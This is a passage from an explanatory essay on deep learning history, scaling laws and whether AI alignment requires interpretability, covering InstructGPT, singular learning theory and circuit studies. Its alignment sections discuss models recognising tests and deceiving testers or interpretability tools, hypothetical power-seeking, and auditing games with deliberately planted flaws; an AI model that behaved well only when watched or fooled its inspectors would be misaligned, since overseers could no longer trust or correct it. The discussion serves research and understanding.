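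Ioffe and Szegedy had an explanation for why this should help. Each layer takes its inputs from the layers before it, so whenever training changes the earlier layers, the later ones have to readjust to different inputs. They called this change in inputs internal covariate shift, and expected that fixing the mean and variance of each layer's inputs would reduce it. Their image classifier reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps, and other researchers adopted both the method and the explanation.

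Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image classifier without batch normalisation, another with it, and a third with random noise added to every activation straight after normalisation. The noise had a non-zero mean, and its distribution changed at every training step, so it put back the instability that batch normalisation supposedly removed.

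| Network | Stability of layer inputs | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Fairly stable | Slowest of the three |
| Batch-normalised | Only slightly more stable than plain | Fast |
| Batch-normalised, then noise | Less stable than plain | Almost as fast as without noise |

When they added the same noise to the plain network, it did not train at all.

They also measured covariate shift in a way that relates more closely to training. For each layer, they computed how training would change its weights, then updated all the earlier layers and computed the change again. If batch normalisation reduced the shift, the two results should have been closer in networks that used it, but they were often further apart. In a simplified 25-layer network, the two results were nearly the same throughout training without batch normalisation. Adding it made them almost unrelated, yet the network trained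 much better.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation works by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. If the loss is jagged, the direction that lowers it can change after a small step, so a large step can raise the loss. With batch normalisation, the direction stays accurate over a longer distance, so developers can take larger steps. Several other ways of rescaling activations smoothed the loss and sped up training about as well, even though they made the layers' inputs shift more than in a network without normalisation. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, also from 2018, suggested that the method helps in a different way, by letting training adjust the length and direction of a unit's weights separately.

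Batch normalisation worked even though researchers spent three years using it with what looks like the wrong explanation. This did little harm, because anyone who added it to a new network could see within hours whether the loss fell faster. The Navy had no such check on its lime juice. The wrong explanation was even useful, since it led Ioffe and Szegedy to the method. The better explanation took longer to become useful. Layer normalisation, a related method used in the first large language models, dates from 2016, two years before Santurkar's experiment.

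### Scaling laws

Trial and error gets expensive when one training run costs millions of dollars, so developers need to estimate the result before they start. They use scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute (the amount of calculation in training).

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with up to 16 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), on up to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They fitted the results with this formula:

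L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is what the model's limited size adds to the loss, and the third is what limited training data adds. Both shrink slowly as N and D grow. With α at about 0.34, doubling N cuts the second term by only a fifth.

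*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the fitted constants to more decimal places than the original paper: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. Readers can use them to compare Gopher and Chinchilla, which took roughly the same compute to train. Gopher already existed and had 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their prediction that a model a quarter of that size would do better if trained on over four times as much text.

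| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| A/N<sup>α</sup> | 0.0532 | 0.0852 |
| B/D<sup>β</sup> | 0.2206 | 0.1423 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.921 |
| Predicted loss with the 2024 constants | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla loses a little by being smaller and gains more from the extra data. It did beat Gopher, on a wide range of tests.

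The last row of the table uses constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from 240 of the original models, whose results they read off a published graph. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up. For Gopher's compute budget, the original constants give an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while the corrected ones give about 72 billion, close to Chinchilla's actual size. Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen that size partly by using two other methods, which did not depend on the faulty fit.

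A scaling law of this kind summarises past experiments without explaining them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original models well, but predicts larger ones less accurately the further it extrapolates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that many developers now train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

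The formula also predicts nothing except loss. The 0.046 difference in loss between the two models means that the typical probability given to the correct next token rises from 14.0% for Gopher to 14.6% for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which was more than seven points better than Gopher. Nobody could have used the formula to predict that gain or which subjects it would come from. The loss is an average over a very large amount of text, so a model can acquire a new skill, or a new tendency to deceive, while the average hardly changes. N and D also give no information about what goals, if any, the model learns from the text. The two exclusive-or networks described earlier had the same loss on their training data but behaved differently elsewhere.

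### The bitter lesson and the record to 2026

Three years before Chinchilla, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) had drawn a general rule from the success of this approach. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision into their programs. This helped at first, but computation kept getting cheaper, and programs that relied on search and learning overtook them. Sutton added that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

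Sutton's essay is about what to build into a system, though people sometimes use it as an argument against trying to understand neural networks. Someone can accept that hand-written rules for recognising cats are a waste of time and still want to know how a trained network recognises them. The lesson also depends on having plenty of data and computation. Breiman had 25,000 training examples and a 1970s computer for his chlorine tree, so it was sensible to make up for that by basing the tree's questions on chemistry.

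The record since then fits Sutton's prediction well. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June 2026, as ProPakistani reported, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By November, Epoch AI had given Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this 13-point gain was nearly a year's normal progress in five months.

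AI systems now do some of the trial and error themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Tasks that would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
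| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to the work, and that some of its researchers use up to $23,000 of computation a day on coding agents. None of this required fully understanding how the agents work inside. The claim that capability depends on understanding was therefore wrong for the years from 2012 to 2026, and the index shows no sign yet that the present methods are about to stop working.

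### Whether understanding would have been faster or cheaper

Someone who accepts this record can still reply that trial and error was a slow and wasteful way to achieve it. The history of scaling laws offers an unusual chance to estimate the waste. Under an earlier scaling law, from 2020, developers were to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. With ten times the compute, they should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this pattern with GPT-3 and Gopher, training each on about 300 billion tokens.

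The advice was wrong partly because of how the researchers had run their experiments. Developers normally shrink the training steps over the course of a run, and the small steps at the end improve the model a good deal. In the 2020 study, the researchers used one schedule for all runs and treated the loss partway through a long run as the result of a short one. Those losses were measured before the small steps, so they made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the comparison between adding data and adding parameters.

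With the 2024 constants, the formula implies that a model with about 47 billion parameters, trained on 885 billion tokens, would have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute. That is a large saving on a very expensive run, but not compared with the overall pace of progress. By Moore's law, the same money buys twice as much computation about every two years, and developers were also spending more each year.

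The understanding that would have saved the money came from better-controlled experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues found the mistake by running these experiments and measuring the loss, and they did not need to look inside any network. This is good evidence for Rahimi and Recht, who had asked for this kind of care. It gives little support to the view that progress depends on understanding components, and it is hard to name a saving of similar size that came from explaining a network's neurons or circuits.

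*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the most hopeful case that theory will make deep learning more efficient. It concedes that theory plays little part in daily practice, but expects a mature theory to give better results for the same compute and data, speed up training and reduce the time spent adjusting settings. Theory that explains training settings has already started to reduce that time.

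Some of the harm from not understanding networks is impossible to measure, because nobody knows how many good training algorithms researchers rejected for doing badly on networks that suited the old algorithm. The harm from insisting on understanding, which includes LeCun's lost decade, is just as uncertain. Coding agents will probably change both, since they make it easier to try a thousand variations and keep the best, but also easier to run experiments like Santurkar's, which most researchers skipped for three years while batch normalisation was working.

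## Why alignment was said to need understanding when capability did not, 2019 to 2025

Trial and error made language models better behaved as well as more capable. In the best-known early example, OpenAI improved InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, without examining its internal workings. Even so, many researchers who accepted that capability could advance this way argued that alignment could not, or at least not for long.

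### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, retrained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
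2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. The developers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers.
3. The developers trained the first model, on 31,000 prompts, to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. Training the reward model lowers −log σ(r<sub>better</sub> − r<sub>worse</sub>) for each pair, where r is an answer's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). The gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer: 50% of the time for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. The third step also included a penalty for drifting far from the model from the first step, because a model trained too hard on an imperfect score starts to exploit the score's errors.

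Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time over those of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should add nothing to the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT could also follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, though over 96% of its training data was in English.

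"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) is a clear counterexample to the claim that developers cannot make models behave better without understanding them. Fine-tuning GPT-3 models on demonstrations and rankings from about forty contractors, without explaining any of their neurons, produced a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose outputs labelers preferred to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

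Ouyang and colleagues trained the model to win the contractors' approval, though, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The contractors could reward only what they noticed, so the result is little evidence about tasks too hard for them to judge. Ouyang and colleagues also could not measure honesty, which would have required comparing the model's statements with its beliefs. "Since the model is a big black box, we can't infer its beliefs," they wrote, so they measured whether its statements were true instead. A model that states truths because people approve of them will pass that test as long as people don't prefer a falsehood.

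### What training data leave open

Two networks can do equally well on their training data but behave differently on other inputs, as the two exclusive-or networks described earlier did. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that tests therefore cannot give enough assurance about widely used, general AI systems. They add that training may favour the wrong solution even when the data distinguish it from the right one.

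Their argument comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes an idealised learner that gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates the probabilities after seeing n examples. Suppose that U is a simple but misaligned solution and V a complicated but aligned one. For large n, the learner's odds are roughly

log(P(U)/P(V)) ≈ Δλ·log n − Δℓ·n

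Here Δλ measures how much more complex V is, and Δℓ is how much lower its average loss is. The first term favours U and the second favours V. Since n grows faster than log n, the second term eventually outweighs the first, but n may have to be very large.

For example, suppose Δλ is 10 and the two solutions differ only in a situation that occurs in one example in a million, where V's loss is lower by 1. Then Δℓ is 0.000001, and the learner favors U until it has seen about 190 million examples, about 190 of which show the rare situation. If the situation never occurs in training, Δℓ is zero, and more data only make the learner favor U more strongly. This is the worrying case for alignment, because developers cannot put a real opportunity to seize power into the training data.

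Real training does not work exactly like this ideal learner, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks behaved similarly, first approaching a simple solution and later moving to a more complex one. In that experiment, however, the simple solution generalised, which is what people would usually want, and the complex one memorised the training tasks.

The argument therefore also requires good behaviour to be more complicated than the shortcuts that imitate it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think it is, because human values involve so many exceptions and subtle distinctions. InstructGPT is some evidence against this view. Its training generalised to code and other languages much as its developers hoped, which suggests that "do what the user asks" may be fairly simple to learn.

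People who argue that alignment needs understanding also answer the objection that trial and error has been enough so far. They point to the boiler explosions of the steam age, and to nuclear power plants, which they say nobody could run safely without nuclear physics. The comparison is fair, though engineers also learned a lot from the boiler explosions.

### Good behaviour during tests

Tests are much less informative if a model can recognize them. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that checking a model for deception by talking to it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers have some value, but nobody would rely on them.

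Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had already said that, if the company's other research succeeded, it expected to produce models that seemed aligned even on very hard tests, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave. Such results could mean either that alignment was easy or that the models were very good at deceiving their testers.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that an aligned model passes each test 99% of the time while a deceptive one passes 50% of the time. After ten independent passes, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to about 0.01%. But if a deceptive model recognises tests and also passes 99% of the time, the chance is still 10% after a thousand passes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already showed signs of recognising tests in 2025.

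One reply to the comparison with terrorists is that police catch them without reading their minds, by checking records and secretly watching people. Developers can likewise examine what models do in ordinary use, or make tests that models are less likely to recognise as tests.

A model might also deceive the tools used to inspect its internals. Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) draws on conversations with Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability who then led a team at OpenAI, to describe his reasons for the work. According to Hubinger, Olah expected internal inspection to help a lot as long as the model was not trying to deceive the tools. He also hoped to use the tools in training to reward a model for reaching its answers in the right way, much as teachers ask students to show their work. He recognised that such training could produce a model that only looks good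 to the tools.

Amodei recommended against this use for models that companies release. He wanted interpretability to work like a test set, which is kept out of training. Under this approach, developers should not train on what the tools find or consult them too often during one training run, because each change they make in response leaks some information about the test into training. This restriction is awkward because developers usually look for problems in order to fix them.

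### When there is no second attempt

Trial and error works only when people can survive the errors. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that alignment will at some point have to work on the first real attempt. He imagined people testing whether Bob would be a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a town and watching him. Bob would know that the townspeople could still remove him, so his good behaviour there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

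In March 2020 Daniel Filan gave a more technical example in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody had factorised. A model could behave well until its input contained the factors, and developers could not test for this without knowing the factors. Filan wanted developers to understand a model's internal mechanisms well enough to tell, before releasing it, whether it could cause human extinction and might try to.

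Olah's main hope was similar. He said interpretability gives developers a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. They can inspect the trained model, throw it away if it has learned something dangerous, and train another. In effect, this makes trial and error possible again, because the errors happen before anyone depends on the model.

Filan rejected the alternative of making AI systems more powerful gradually and fixing problems as they appear, because there will always be a first time that people use a system of a given power, and the problems may appear suddenly. Whether problems will appear suddenly is probably the most important disagreement here. If they grow smoothly instead, developers will see mild versions first.

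A commenter on Soares's post used the Wright brothers to argue for the gradual approach. The commenter pointed out that the brothers, who are sometimes praised for solving steering before adding an engine, did so by building better and better gliders. They distrusted the published data on wings, so they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and tested over 200 shapes. By the end of 1902 they had made more than a thousand glides. The story gives both sides some support, since measuring wings in a wind tunnel is a way of understanding components. The brothers' approach also depended on gliders having the same steering problems as aeroplanes, and weak AI models are useful in the same way only if they share the problems of strong ones.

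Soares's argument also implies a limit on what understanding can achieve. A theory of how AI systems think would get its first real test on the first powerful systems. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is right to about one part in two billion at the speed of a satellite, but at half the speed of light the true energy is 24% higher. Engineers who had tested the formula only on satellites would have had little warning of that error. Soares therefore suggested asking as little as possible of those systems, so that an imperfect theory might be good enough, as Newton's mechanics is for putting a satellite into orbit.

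### Telling real solutions from false ones

Developers can easily tell when a change has made a model more capable, because a score goes up. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls this kind of work "number-go-up" research and argues that at least some alignment research is much harder to evaluate. InstructGPT's 85% was also such a number, but it measured the contractors' preferences, which are only a stand-in for alignment.

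Soares thought that the lack of a mature science of AI would defeat any attempt at regulation. He imagined that governments had stopped AI development and that officials had to decide which company could continue. In this scenario, one company reports that its AI rarely says bad words, another that, according to its tests, its AI cannot yet deceive people, and a third that it will have its AIs report one another. Officials, he argued, would have no good way to choose. A defender of Soares's post compared machine learning to ancient medicine, which had useful rules of thumb but no explanation of why they worked.

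Soares said he would be persuaded that researchers understood AI systems if they wrote small programs by hand to do things AI systems had so far done only through training, and if they predicted strange failures before anyone observed them. This standard is useful because outsiders can check whether researchers meet it. For example, an official who cannot follow a theory can still see whether its predictions come true.

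Researchers can test a proposed safety method without a full theory. In the auditing game that Olah's team was using by 2019, one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another must find the change using only interpretability tools, without seeing any of the mistakes. Amodei reported that Anthropic had since played a version of this game with a language model. Several teams found the planted flaw, and some of them made good use of interpretability.

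Games like this give alignment research a score of its own. Their main weakness is that people choose and plant the flaws, so a tool that reliably finds them may still miss one that arises by itself in training.

### Whether a science of AI would help capability first

Soares wanted a science of AI but expected it to be dangerous. He predicted that researchers who looked inside a model would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Untangling it might let them direct the model towards the right goals, but would also make it more efficient and accurate. He guessed that the big gains in capability would come first. His preferred policy was to stop building more powerful AI and look for another way to a good future, such as copying human minds into computers. His second choice was to "make AI a science again", but only if somebody could keep the science from leading to catastrophe first.

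Olah had considered the same risk in 2019 and was willing to take it. If understanding proved the best way to design models, progress would speed up, but developers would also understand the systems they were working with. He compared the situation at the time to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have never seen anyone analyse a bridge may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. If understanding did not help with design, it would not speed up progress, and developers could still use it to inspect models.

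In a comment on Hubinger's post, Olah added that deliberate design was still far behind trial and error, so he expected understanding networks to help safety well before any speedup in capabilities. The best example he could name of it improving capabilities was a paper on removing checkerboard patterns from computer-generated images.

Another commenter worried that a little understanding might be worse than none if it let developers build powerful systems but not control them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that this worry requires several extra assumptions about where the danger begins and how close the field is to it. It would also mean that developers must pass through the dangerous stage to reach full understanding, so their best options would be to hurry through it or work in secret. Shah preferred the simpler view that people who understand their systems are more likely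 to build ones that do what they want.

So far, explanations of neurons and circuits have done very little to improve capability, which supports Olah's view. But this is weak evidence against Soares, because his prediction was about a mature science that does not yet exist.

### How hard alignment is, and what understanding would cost

All these arguments matter less if alignment turns out to be easy. Anthropic organised its research around not knowing how hard it would be, and described a range of scenarios.

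| Scenario | Difficulty of alignment | What Anthropic expected to matter most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as InstructGPT's, are largely enough | Preventing misuse and social disruption |
| Intermediate, easier | Catastrophe is possible, but steady improvements can prevent it | Refining methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from an AI that follows written principles |
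| Intermediate, harder | Catastrophe is possible, and steady improvements may not be enough | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people | Proving the danger so that the world stops |

On this view, alignment requires understanding only in some scenarios. It is hard to tell which scenario is real, because the most pessimistic ones may look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic thought researchers might be able to use interpretability to tell them apart, though it expected even this to be very hard. Understanding could therefore be useful even if alignment proves easy, because developers would not otherwise know that it was easy.

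Understanding neural networks from the inside might also take too much effort. In 2020 Shah replied to Filan that even with a degree in computer science he did not understand mechanistically how his laptop worked, although engineers had designed it to be understandable, an advantage neural networks lack. Filan answered that no single person needs to understand a whole laptop, as long as the company's engineers understand its parts and how they fit together. Shah accepted this and dropped the example, but still held that understanding networks might take too much effort.

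Shah estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50, while researchers had spent around ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 per person-year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. At the same ratio, understanding a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $5 trillion. Filan expected the ratio to fall, because the first team had to learn what to look for and AI systems can now do some of the labelling. Shah expected explanations to get harder once models used concepts that people lack.

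Shah listed other ways to prevent a catastrophe, including laws against building powerful AI, more cautious researchers, standard safety tests and better training methods. He found each more plausible than developers spotting a dangerous model by understanding its mechanisms. He still wanted more people to work on understanding models, because it could support several of the other approaches. This is a good reason to fund interpretability, but it does not show that alignment depends on it.

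By 2025 the main concern was that understanding might come too late. Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, which would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other flaws. He argued that people could neither prove nor rule out these dangers without such a tool, and that this helped to explain why the debate had become so polarised. He would "bet strongly" on having the tool within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems worked.

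Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, at least three years earlier than Amodei was willing to bet on. The company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, it had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of a year or two over China, and that the country could use part of that time to work on interpretability.

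## Taking networks apart component by component, 2020 to 2025

Amodei's hope for a brain scan for AI rested on work begun about five years earlier, when a few researchers started to take trained networks apart and explain the pieces. They eventually explained some very small networks almost completely. With larger networks, they spent much of their time working out which pieces to study.

### Features and circuits in an image classifier

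Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, drew on thousands of hours of studying single neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. Each feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, and sometimes it is just one neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
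3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

They presented these claims as speculation and noted that the biologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839, of which two were right and one was badly wrong.

Their best evidence came from neurons that detect curves, each of which responds to curves at one angle. When the researchers rotated a picture, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They also set the weights of some curve detectors by hand, using only their explanation of how such detectors work, and the handmade versions behaved much like the trained ones. Soares later wanted researchers to do this on a larger scale, writing by hand what AI systems had learned through training.

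Other neurons were harder to explain. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Another detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but in the next layer the weights spread this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which ones matter.

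The claim that similar features form in different networks had only anecdotal support. Curve detectors had turned up in several image classifiers, but nobody had carefully compared whole circuits. Still, Olah and colleagues hoped that with enough effort people could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about circuits. Each statement about a circuit would be small enough to test, for example by predicting the effect of editing a weight.

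### A network that adds on a circle

That hope came closest to being fulfilled on a much smaller problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. A transformer is the design behind nearly all language models. It has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which process the information at each position.

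The network places each number on a circle. It gives the number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Turning by wa and then by wb leads to the angle of a + b, and going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113. The network stores cosines and sines instead of the angles themselves, so it has to combine them with the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

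sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. With k = 14, and ignoring full turns, the angle for 100 is 140.2° and the angle for 50 is 70.1°. The first identity gives (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) ≈ −0.864, which is the cosine of 210.3°, the angle for 37.

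One value of k is not enough, because some wrong answers land at almost the same angle as the right one. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Here are the scores for the right answer and two wrong ones, with the five values weighted equally for simplicity.

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
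| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, 45 would be nearly indistinguishable from 37. Adding the other scores separates them.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, removing or overwriting part of a network and measuring the effect. When they removed everything from the output except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had apparently been noise. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse. They also found ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. Finally, they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple formulas, and accuracy did not change.

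The explanation also showed why the network improved suddenly during training. The network learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and found that the circle method had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

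An internal measurement showed progress thousands of passes before test scores did, which is encouraging for anyone who worries about sudden changes in AI systems. But the measurement used the frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have made it without knowing how training would turn out. Nanda and colleagues also said they could not predict when a jump would happen, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

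Whether a network looks simple can depend on the mathematical terms researchers use to describe it. Networks that multiply modulo a prime looked messy for years because people analysed them with the waves that suit addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that these networks become simple once each number is written as a power of a fixed base, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Other networks that look incomprehensible may be simple when described in other terms, but researchers can't know this until they find those terms.

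The modular addition work also gives some reason to doubt that similar circuits form in every network. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, simpler networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here instead of five.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, learned from ordinary text and does many things at once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain one of them. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They found that it does this roughly as follows:

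1. Some attention heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Two of the heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

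A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. On these sentences, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The averages came from similar sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the clue about the repeated name. The gap shrank to about 3.10, or odds of 22 to 1. They measure the circuit's faithfulness by the share of the original gap that remains, here 87%.

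The 87% does not measure how much of the computation the researchers understood, because they left all of the model's roughly 37,000 neurons running normally. When they removed the neurons in every layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so those neurons contribute something the circuit leaves out. They also did not work out how the heads in the second step choose which word to attend to.

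The explanation predicted a weakness. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while mentioning John a third time lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, much as someone could have thought to fool CLIP by labeling an apple.

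### Self-repair and causal scrubbing

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do little of this copying, took over. Researchers call this self-repair. The team suspected that it arose because GPT-2 was trained with random parts switched off at each step.

Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. A head can produce most of a behavior in the intact model and still seem unimportant when removed, because other heads compensate. Jonas and Kording had the same difficulty with transistors that can substitute for one another, but in GPT-2 some of the heads that compensate have a different function before the ablation.

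Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. If the circuit contains everything relevant, both should get worse by the same amount. This held for heads chosen at random and for whole groups of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ, they found a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire gap. They could not check all of the roughly 67 million subsets of the 26 heads. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so the faithfulness score alone would not have shown that anything was missing.

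The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing part. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later layers that rely on its usual value. Substituting the average output disrupts them less, but the average can also be a value that never occurs in the working model. For example, a neuron whose output is always either +1 or −1 may have an average of 0.

A more basic limitation is that ablation tests which components matter, but not whether an explanation of what they do is correct. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests the explanation. Researchers replace a component's activation with its activation on a different input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the output should not get worse.

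The exclusive-or network A from earlier, which computes relu(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − 2·relu(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1), shows how this works. Suppose someone says that its first hidden unit signals "at least one input is 1". Then (1, 0) and (1, 1) should be interchangeable for that unit. But the unit's value is 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), and swapping in the 2 changes the output for (1, 0) from 1 to 2, so the description fails the test. If someone says instead that the unit adds the inputs, the test allows swaps only between inputs with the same total, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output stays the same. Removing units one by one could not have distinguished these descriptions, because both units matter under either one.

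### Superposition

Attention heads are large components that do many jobs, and single neurons often do many jobs too. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes an experiment in which small networks had to store five features in two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but if the features are rarely active, a network can store all five as directions 72° apart, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

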